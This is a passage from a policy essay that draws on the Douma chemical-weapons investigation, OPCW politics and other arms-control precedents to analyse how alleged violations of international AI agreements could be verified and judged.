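The Syrian and Russian governments said that opposition fighters and rescue workers had staged the attack. In one version, the fighters and rescue workers placed ordinary cylinders and splashed bleach to imitate the effects of chlorine. The team's chemists tested this claim using phenols, compounds present in concrete. Chlorine atoms attach to a phenol one at a time. Bleach can add up to three, but chemists have documented the addition of a fourth only with chlorine gas at high concentrations. Laboratories found a phenol with four chlorine atoms in concrete from the room under the roof cylinder, and in a pillow cover and paint flakes from the bedroom.

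The inspectors had also taken conifer wood from both buildings. It contained two chlorinated compounds, and chlorine gas is the only substance known to produce both without another chemical. No chemist had published this when the attack took place. A forger would have had to plant evidence that investigators did not yet know to look for, on pieces of wood they might never have collected.

The concrete with the four-chlorine compound is a weak point in this evidence because a third party collected it, the day after the attack, and a laboratory did not receive it until 24 July. The team said it had reconstructed the chain of custody for those three and a half months. A sceptic can reject this sample, but that leaves the pillow cover, the paint and the wood, which the OPCW's inspectors collected themselves.

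Chemical analysis also cannot rule out Syria's other version, in which somebody opened the valve of a full cylinder, because chlorine would leave the same markers whoever released it. To rebut that version, the team relied on its witnesses and on engineers who compared the damage with drop trials and simulations.

### The two inspectors

In May 2019 a group of British academics who disputed the attack published a leaked 15-page document by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson had studied the cylinders, apparently on his own initiative, and thought they had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. His dissent was probably honest, and he drew no firm conclusion. But within days the academics announced that staging was now "beyond reasonable doubt", al-bab reports.

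The OPCW said that Henderson's work touched on responsibility, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, and that he had been told to give it to the new attribution team. This is a poor reason for leaving his work out of the 2019 report, because the report discussed three outside analyses of how the cylinders had landed, which touched on responsibility just as much. The OPCW later gave a better reason, that Henderson had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' work. The investigative network Bellingcat also examined his study and referred to significant problems with it in *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 3* (2020).

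Brendan Whelan's criticism deserved more attention because he belonged to the mission and wrote most of its first draft. In a June 2018 email that WikiLeaks later published, he objected that some of the chlorinated compounds were present at only one or two parts per billion. The objection is serious because treated timber and tap water can also contain such compounds, so finding them means little until someone has measured their normal levels. Other leaked papers recorded toxicologists' doubts that chlorine could have made people collapse and foam at the mouth so fast.

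On the first point, the 2023 report relied mainly on where chlorinated compounds were found. The most heavily chlorinated ones were close to the cylinder, only less chlorinated ones were found in the street, and a control sample from 20 metres away had no reportable amount. One control sample is a weak baseline, but the pattern is hard to explain by tap water. On the second point, the team had two computer models showing very high concentrations of gas inside the building, and it gave a new toxicologist anonymised accounts from 55 people. But Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, argues that the report contains the same anomalies the inspectors had identified and leaves them unresolved.

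Whelan's public statements were less careful than his email. He surfaced in October 2019 under the name "Alex". According to al-bab (2019), sympathisers quoted him as saying that most of the Douma team thought the OPCW's reports "scientifically impoverished, procedurally irregular and possibly fraudulent". Al-bab also reported a claim that he had been in charge of collecting samples at the scene, but he had stayed in Damascus because he lacked the training for field work. He reportedly claimed that his draft had described a "non chemical-related event". The leaked draft listed this as one possibility and did not rule out a chemical attack.

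### How the OPCW fed the doubt

The OPCW had good reasons for secrecy, since witnesses had faced threats and a state that disliked the findings might have targeted the experts. But outsiders had to take the work on trust, and the organisation did little to earn that trust once the leaks began. *Denying the Obvious*, published by al-bab, calls the press office's first answers about Henderson's document "singularly uninformative". The OPCW published its detailed reply to Russia only because Russia had insisted on making its own critique an official document.

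Two days after the leak, the OPCW suspended Henderson and had him escorted from the building. In February 2020 its director-general, Fernando Arias, told member states that the two men were not whistleblowers and that their conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". An internal investigation had found that both had breached confidentiality, and the OPCW censured Whelan.

Whelan won his appeal to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The tribunal hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The judgment went almost unnoticed for about six months, until supporters publicised it on 30 April 2026. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal set aside disciplinary decisions from 2020 and 2022 because the OPCW had not properly told Whelan what he was charged with. It awarded him €2,000 in costs and €20,000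 in damages, compared with the €350,000 in damages he had first sought.

The ruling does not prove that the Douma attack was a hoax, although some of Assad's defenders treated it as proof. Almassian, who sympathises with Whelan, and al-bab, which does not, both say that the judges did not decide what happened in Douma. Even Whelan (2026) wrote that the result "isn't an absolute win". An employer can deny an employee a fair hearing whether or not the employee is right, so the ruling is almost no evidence either way about the attack itself.

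The OPCW had answered its critics partly by pointing to an investigation of them, and the unfairness of that investigation affects how far an observer can trust the organisation. An observer who suspects that the OPCW would have blamed Syria whatever the evidence cannot give its finding much weight. The OPCW could have reduced that suspicion with little effort in 2019 by printing Henderson's calculations beside those of the three outside experts and explaining why they differed.

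### Why deniers go after custody

Suspicion of planting limits a sample's likelihood ratio in much the same way, and a formula can separate its effect from that of laboratory error. Let t be the chance that somebody planted the sample although the accused is innocent, and f the chance that the laboratory gets a positive result from a clean sample. If a real attack or a successful plant always tests positive, then

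likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (t + (1 − t) × f)

However small f becomes, the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ t. With a 1 per cent chance of planting, that is 100.

| Chance of planting | Ratio if 1 clean sample in 1,000 tests positive | Ratio if 1 in 1,000,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |

In the middle row, making the laboratory a thousand times more reliable raises the ratio only from 91 to 100. If planting also becomes ten times less likely, the ratio rises to 999.

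A denier can use this arithmetic in reverse. Suppose an observer starts with a 1 per cent suspicion of planting and a nearly perfect laboratory. To cut the ratio from 100 to 10, the denier has to raise the suspicion of planting to 10 per cent, and a few questions about who held the sample may be enough. To cut it as far by attacking the chemistry, the denier would have to persuade the observer that about one clean sample in 11 tests positive, a claim specialists would dismiss.

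The Russian Federation's *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents* (2020) follows this logic on the 2017 attacks at Ltamenah. It objects that the White Helmets, a rescue service in opposition areas, handed over samples in another country months after the attacks, so nobody could be confident that the samples came from Ltamenah. Metal fragments from the attack of 24 March 2017 did reach the Fact-Finding Mission almost eleven months later, on 19 February 2018. The paper adds that someone could have copied Syria's recipe for sarin, which was no longer secret because Syria had explained it to the OPCW and an American ship had destroyed some of the ingredients. That is possible, though it would have been difficult and dangerous.

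The paper also contests some of the chemistry. Sarin on painted metal at Birjinni had lasted nearly four years, but Russia asked why laboratories had found intact sarin on metal so long after the attack, given that it breaks down within hours in warm weather. The paper's question about why four blood and hair samples from the attack of 30 March showed no sign of sarin was fairer, but it appears beside the claim that there was no evidence the witnesses even existed. The paper also treats "reasonable grounds to believe" as an admission of failure, although the team had chosen that standard in advance. A reader without training in chemistry would have trouble telling the good objection from the bad ones.

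Investigators can raise the limit by getting samples from people who could not have colluded, so that no single forger could have reached them all.

### False accusations in Korea and Ukraine

Governments do sometimes invent charges, so a suspicion that evidence was planted is not always cynical. In early 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. They refused to let the International Committee of the Red Cross investigate. A commission of sympathetic foreign scientists, led in practice by the British biochemist Joseph Needham, toured the area that summer and endorsed the accusation. Chinese and North Korean officials supplied nearly all of the commission's evidence, which included specimens, witnesses and confessions from captured American airmen. The airmen withdrew their confessions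 after their release.

In 1998 the historian Kathryn Weathersby and the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg published translations of 12 Soviet documents from 1952 and 1953 in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project. In one, a former Soviet adviser in North Korea said that officials had prepared two false contamination sites for the visiting scientists, and that advisers had then set off explosions near the scientists' lodgings to frighten them into leaving early. In another, dated May 1953, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the accusations were fictitious.

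Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, Canadian historians who believe the original charge, have questioned whether the documents are authentic. A Japanese newspaper obtained them as handwritten copies made in a Russian archive, and no one has published photographs of the originals. The officials who wrote them were also caught up in a power struggle after Stalin's death, and some had an interest in blaming rivals for the affair. Even so, a forger would have had to get many names and minor details right. Separate support came from Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's medical service in Korea and called the affair a false alarm in an essay that a Chinese magazine published in 2013, after his death. He wrote that soldiers had found insects on the snow and reported them sincerely, and that his superiors had publicised the charge before anyone had checked. If he was right, the fabrication began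 as a mistake that nobody dared to correct.

Russia did not need forged samples to make its charges about Ukraine. After invading in February 2022, it accused the US Defense Department of funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The funding was real and public, but it came from a programme set up after the Soviet collapse to secure dangerous materials, and in Ukraine it paid for safer laboratories and disease tracking. Russia also produced papers showing that laboratories had destroyed pathogens as the invasion started. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy pathogens that shelling might release. Russia also cited an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes.

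Russia called a formal consultative meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, only the second in the treaty's history. They met in Geneva in August and September 2022 but could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then became the first state to use the convention's procedure for complaining to the Security Council, and proposed a commission of inquiry. On 2 November 2022, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the three vetoes.

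Nearly all of Russia's exhibits were things that a lawful public health programme would also produce, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. Someone making an accusation about AI could easily do the same, by publishing genuine chip contracts and data centre plans with a sinister reading of what they were for. Lowering the standard of proof to defeat deniers would make such charges more dangerous. In the earlier example of training data on software flaws, a panel that convicted on the data alone would catch nearly every attacker but also convict four out of five innocent developers.

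### Who is persuaded

If weak evidence helps the state denying a charge, uncommitted states should respond to the quality of the evidence, and there is some sign that they do. In 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Only one other member of the Security Council supported Russia's case against the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. But alliances could explain much of both results, and abstentions are hard to interpret. Norway and Albania, both NATO members, abstained in the vote on the laboratories, and they are unlikely to have thought Russia's claims were partly true.

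Expertise seems to make manufactured doubt less effective. Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that Russia's campaign against the Douma report had little effect inside the OPCW, because the staff and most delegations knew the subject well. al-bab (2020) interprets the campaign as partly an attempt to discredit the attribution team before it reported. By the time the team blamed the Syrian air force, Russia and Syria had already dismissed the team as illegal and refused to cooperate with it, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*.

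The general public is easier to unsettle. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side thought the experts agreed less than those who saw only the counts did, even when the counts showed strong agreement. None of the questions concerned weapons or accusations against a government, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a real dispute. But the result suggests that someone denying a violation may need only one articulate dissenting expert to create doubt.

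### Whether AI makes denial easier

AI disputes look harder to settle in several respects. Digital records are easier to forge than a sarin sample, so a company's private logs prove less when fabrication is suspected. The Olympic Destroyer malware, for example, contained a false clue pointing to North Korea. Even a second company's logs may not help much if both companies compete with the accused, as in the Kimi K3 dispute.

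An accuser could plant evidence without access to the accused's computers. For example, a developer could watermark its model's text, post large amounts of it online, wait for rivals to collect it with the rest of the web, and then announce that it had found the watermark in their models.

Violations of an AI agreement would often have no victims. Anyone who denied the Douma attack had to explain what happened to 43 named people. Assad's defenders offered explanations, and each one gave investigators something to check. A developer accused of an illegal training run can deny that it happened without offering any such explanation.

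Many of the people best able to judge an AI dispute work for companies with something to gain from the outcome. Chemical weapons investigators can use designated laboratories in many countries that have little stake in who wins a war. In an AI dispute, a government that wants a dissenting expert could find a qualified one who works for the accused company, and another who owns shares in a competitor. Either might be sincere, which makes it harder for outsiders to dismiss what they say.

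Alleged AI violations would be much easier to investigate in one respect, which is access to the evidence. The inspectors at Douma needed Syrian and Russian permission to reach the site, and their advance team came under fire on the way. Anyone with enough computing power can test a published model such as Kimi K3 from another continent, and if two laboratories disagree, a third can run the same test on an identical copy the next day. The yellow rain dispute might have been much shorter if every laboratory could have tested the same leaf samples.

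Open testing also gives deniers results to cite. Suppose 50 competent teams test a model and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it. The chance that at least one team does so is about 92 per cent, and the accused will cite that team's result. Counting all the results solves this problem, but only if the teams announce their tests before they know the outcomes.

All of this depends on the developer having published the model. A state that had broken a treaty would be foolish to publish its model, and it could delete the files more easily than Syria got rid of two steel cylinders.

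## Access to the evidence and the body that judges it

A laboratory can test only what the holder of the evidence hands over, and evidence that stays with its holder can be lost. OPCW investigators wanted to examine the Douma cylinders in The Hague, but Syria refused to let the cylinders leave the country. The OPCW then told Syria to keep them in sealed containers and not to move them without written consent. Syria later said an Israeli air strike had destroyed them, but Al-Bab pointed out that the strike hit a site 60 kilometres from where they were supposed to be.

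### Site visits in Syria

The inspectors were in Damascus from 14 April 2018 but did not enter Douma until 21 April, a delay the OPCW (2018) attributed to the security situation. France and the United States accused Russia of obstructing the visit, according to DW. The danger was real, but the delay also gave whoever controlled the buildings time to move evidence.

The attribution team that followed could not enter Syria. In May 2019 the OPCW's head told member states that Syria would not issue visas to the team or show it confidential information about the country's chemical programme, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW*. The team had to rely on satellite images, witnesses outside Syria and samples others had collected. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that a Syrian government opened its records and made witnesses available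 only after Assad fell.

### The inspection that no state has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused member may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands, and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival.

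No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. In its first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for one. An accuser has to name a site, which may reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states don't use the procedure when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron.

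*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection after the Douma attack instead of firing missiles. The OPCW was already on its way to Douma by then, but a challenge inspection could have covered the sites the missiles hit and tested the separate claim that Syria was still making or storing chemical weapons there.

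### Losing one investigator and creating another

The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which determined who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until 2017, depended on the Security Council to renew its mandate. Russia supported its creation in 2015, but after its findings implicated the Syrian government, Russia rejected them and demanded reforms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

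On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate, two days before the Mechanism reported on Khan Shaykhun. Eleven of the Security Council's 15 members voted for the extension, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia argued, reasonably, that the Council should read the report before voting.

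Russia's last veto is harder to defend, because Russia was being offered a review of the methods it had criticised. On 17 November, with the mandate due to expire at midnight, Japan proposed extending it by only 30 days. A United Nations press release shows that the draft also asked the secretary-general for proposals on the Mechanism's structure and methods within 20 days. Bolivia again voted with Russia and China abstained, according to UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons*.

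The Mechanism's supporters then turned to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. If the convention's members can't reach consensus, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to have the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), Russia's delegate expressed "categorical disagreement". Russia argued that attribution is part of the power to coerce states, which belongs to the Security Council alone. Five years later, the Syrian Arab Republic (2023) was still complaining that only 82 of the 193 members had voted for the decision.

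Some of this opposition was about more than protecting Assad. *Chemical weapons*, McLeish's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, lists India, South Africa and the Philippines among the states that also voted no. Opponents then tried to block the funding. That October, a budget that included funds for attribution won 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the two thirds it needed. The full membership passed it the following month by 99 votes to 27. By January 2026 the new team had issued five reports naming the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24.

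### Sudan and the limits of the 2018 decision

Outside Syria, the 2018 vote lets the OPCW help identify the perpetrators of an attack only if the country where it happened asks (*Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, 2018, para. 20). This works when the government is the victim, as in Salisbury, but not when it is the suspect.

Sudan, which voted against the decision, is now the test case. In 2025 the US government determined that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, during the country's civil war. Sudan denied it and set up a national committee to investigate. In July 2026 the United States told the OPCW that such a committee could not replace independent verification and demanded immediate access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026).

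But governments have so far used a milder procedure, a formal request for clarification. If that doesn't resolve a concern within 60 days, a member can ask for a special session of all the parties, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty Article IX*. On 24 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said her staff still lacked detailed enough information. She urged states with evidence to submit it, confidentially if necessary, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026).

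The public evidence does not settle whether anyone used chemical weapons in Sudan. Former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and found their accounts of exposure to toxic chemicals credible, but could not identify the substance or say that anyone had used it as a weapon. Chemical traces may still be in the ground in Sudan, but the government, which denies the charge, controls who can look for them.

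The Biological Weapons Convention provides even less access to evidence because it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger military and commercial secrets.

### What an AI inspector could steal

The argument about secrets is stronger for AI. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the product itself, whereas a rival who got details of a manufacturing process from a chemical plant inspector might still need to build the plant. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The training code and data could be almost as valuable, because a competitor could learn from them how to build the next model.

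The same machines may also hold hospital records or be used by an intelligence agency. The openness a state needs to show that it is complying may therefore make it less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets. But this would do little for data centres that already mix AI with other work.

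Accusers also have secrets to protect. If a government learned of a prohibited run from an engineer inside the company, describing the evidence precisely could expose the engineer. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of checking intelligence findings as a weakness of relying on spies. An inspectorate could receive the evidence in confidence, as Dallafior offered to do over Sudan, but the accused could then fairly object that it had no chance to respond.

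The inspectorate would also have to protect what it learned. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking into its wireless network. An organisation that held the weights of the world's best models would attract many more such attempts.

### Checking a model without seeing it

Chemical weapons inspectors can already check for violations while the host protects unrelated secrets. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. Inspectors can then find out whether a sample contains traces of sarin without learning what else the plant makes. An AI inspectorate would need a similar yes-or-no test that works while the computers are running.

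One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The operator would give inspectors hashes of its model and training records, then compute a proof that the hashed files satisfy an agreed statement, such as "this run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations". The inspectors could check the proof without seeing the files. Researchers have done this for small models, but with current methods the proof takes far more computing than the computation it verifies, which rules it out for the largest training runs.

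A data centre that both governments trust would avoid that problem. Both would inspect the building, chips and software before use. The accused would bring its files encrypted, the machines would run a test whose code both sides had read, and only the result they had agreed to release would leave the building. In the Kimi K3 dispute, such a data centre could compare Anthropic's logs with Moonshot's training data without any outsider reading either.

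However, even a small suspicion that the accuser had rigged the machines would limit how far a positive result could persuade an uncommitted government, just as a suspicion that a soil sample had been planted would. That government could not check the result by reading the files, because the purpose of using the machines was to keep the files secret.

Inspectors could also watch what enters and leaves a data centre. Under the 1987 treaty that banned the SS-20 missile, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left the gate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar check, in which a device on the data centre's external connection records all traffic in a way both sides can trust. Inspectors could later compare this record with the work the operator had declared.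 The record would not cover data that somebody carried in on a disk, so inspectors would have to guard the doors as well.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware next to the chips that would certify that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing the run's size or exact test results. If chips with this hardware were scarce, governments might use them only to test the finished model. These tests could show what the model can do, but not whether its developer had exceeded a limit on training.

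| Method | What inspectors would learn | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centres | How many chips are there | Usable now |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether one statement about the files is true | Works for small models |
| Jointly trusted data centre | The answer to an agreed test | Not built |
| Gateway device | What entered and left by network | Schematic design |
| Chips with built-in guarantees | Whether a run met the requirements | Basic security features on sale, full version not built |

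*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates visits as usable now, though they need many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. It quotes an earlier assessment that the most demanding kind of audit was "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Such an audit would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception.

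### Making failure to account the breach

These methods are necessary because the accused can hide what the accuser is trying to prove. The strongest reply to the argument that AI violations are harder to adjudicate is that negotiators can choose what has to be proved. They could require each state to declare its chips, keep protected logs and explain nearly all of its chip time. A state that could not do so would have broken the agreement, whatever it had used the chips for. Baker and colleagues make the related point that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself or as a sign of a more serious one.

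An agreement could require operators to account for 95 per cent of their chip time. If it did, the operator in the earlier example, which left 11 million of its 28 million chip-hours unexplained, would be in breach whether it had hidden a training run or used inefficient software. The dual-use problem would also disappear, because the purpose of the missing work would no longer matter.

The best evidence that this can work comes from North Korea. In 1992 it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, an account of how much plutonium it had produced. Inspectors took samples whose chemistry did not match that account. The United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and the agency demanded access, but North Korea refused. The board declared it in non-compliance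 in April 1993, less than a year after the first inspection, although no one had found a bomb or the missing plutonium.

It was much faster than the search for Syria's hidden weapons, but the United States had to reveal some intelligence, and the inspectors had to know which sites to ask for. A duty to account is weakest against an undeclared facility, because nobody is comparing its meters with its logs. An agreement can make having such a facility a breach, so an accuser would only have to show that the chips were there. But the building may look like any other data centre from outside, so somebody would have to demand entry. The right to do so would be of little use if governments were as reluctant to invoke it as they have been under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

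Records can be lost even at declared sites. Disks fail and buildings burn down, and a state could also claim that a stray AI agent had deleted its logs. An agreement that accepts such excuses lets cheats use them too, but one that accepts none will punish honest operators for accidents. Requiring operators to keep encrypted copies in several places would reduce this problem, because an honest operator would rarely lose them all. If each of two copies had a 1 per cent chance of being lost in a year, and the causes were independent, an honest operator would lose both about once in 10,000 years. An inspectorate could then reasonably treat the loss of both as a breach.

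False alarms would be much more common. If 500 data centres each reported monthly and 1 per cent of honest reports failed the check by mistake, there would be about 60 false alarms a year. If two reports a year concealed real violations and the check caught both, only about 3 per cent of the alarms would be genuine. A second, independent measurement that cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms would leave about three, and inspectors could visit all of those as well as the two real cases.

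Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with gaps of this kind. In January 2003 Japan admitted that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant, about 3 per cent of what the plant had separated since 1977. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Officials later attributed most of the gap to measurement error, radioactive decay and plutonium that had gone out with the waste. Under a rule that made every such gap a violation, Japan would have been in violation along with North Korea. Somebody therefore has to judge the explanations, which brings back some of the argument about innocent causes that such a rule would avoid.

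A state could also withdraw from an AI agreement, though its departure would at least warn the others. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended that decision, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A large developer could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks, so a state that gave three months' notice under an AI agreement could finish such a run soon after the notice period ended. It could also stop cooperating and start the run at once.

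States that accuse others of violations can also leave an agreement. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, describes how the United States withdrew in 2018 from the deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was complying. A state that sees others leave a deal regardless of what inspectors find has less reason to keep giving inspectors access.

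The duty to account therefore makes a breach much easier to prove, but other governments may not care enough to respond. Syria lost no rights at the OPCW over the gaps in its declaration until investigators had also blamed its air force for chemical attacks. An AI agreement would have to set penalties for poor accounts in advance, or states might treat them as paperwork errors until somebody proved that the secret run had happened.

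### Who would judge

Accascina (2026) points out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that no international body currently has technical staff who can examine an AI developer's work. British and American government institutes test models before release, but under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina wants the other 191 UN members to have the same assurance and cites the IAEA as a precedent, because its inspectors work inside plants that handle nuclear material.

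Norway and Finland put a similar idea to governments in September 2026. Their proposed institution could set standards and help with verification, and Norway's prime minister compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Twenty-two states signed the declaration, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Finland's president said he would prefer a body within the UN but would consider other forms.

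Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, partly because of how the OPCW works with industry. They studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, while nearly half of the arrangements in treaties with more parties used an institution's inspectors. The new organisation would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

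| | OPCW | IAEA | AI body proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | Checks declared chemicals and plants | Accounts for declared nuclear material | Monitors computing remotely |
| Who can start a special inspection | Any member state | The agency itself | Member states, or an automatic alarm |
| Who decides whether there is a breach | Member states | A board of 35 states | Left open |
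| Who can impose binding sanctions | Security Council | Security Council | Left open |

The automatic alarm is the proposal's most useful new idea. A reading above an agreed threshold would trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse a powerful rival or its ally. But the threshold would have to be high. Otherwise, at the alarm rate in the earlier example, inspectors would go to 60 compliant data centres a year. A state could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

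Andersson Sundén and colleagues themselves raise several objections, including that the inspectorate would have trouble keeping good people. OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Those the inspectorate did hire might also hope to work later for the companies they inspected.

They also expect AI inspection methods to need revision every 6 to 24 months. Treaties change more slowly. In October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury poisoning, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding the type of nerve agent used there to the chemical convention's lists, and the change took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. The delay did little harm because the convention's general purpose criterion already banned the agent. An AI limit written as a number of operations would have no such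 general rule behind it, so negotiators would need to let a technical committee adjust the limit without reopening the treaty.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments would judge alleged violations by their political interests. Wasil notes that the OPCW and the IAEA both depend on the Security Council for enforcement, and that Russia protected Syria there. In an AI dispute, the accused might not need a protector, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, each have a veto.

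States could vote without a veto, but that may drive major powers away. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) recommends the method that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. States frustrated by the consensus rule negotiated that ban elsewhere and allowed votes. It attracted 111 signatures, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. An AI agreement reached this way could have a fair judge, but its inspectors could still have no right to enter the most important data centres.

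Under a compromise in place since 2018, the OPCW's investigators publish their findings about Syria without a vote, and governments vote only on what to do about them. An AI inspectorate could work the same way. A permanent mandate would keep it from ending as the Joint Investigative Mechanism did, when its yearly mandate was not renewed. It would still need money, and if members shared the costs as they do at the UN, the United States and China would together pay about 42 per cent of the budget.
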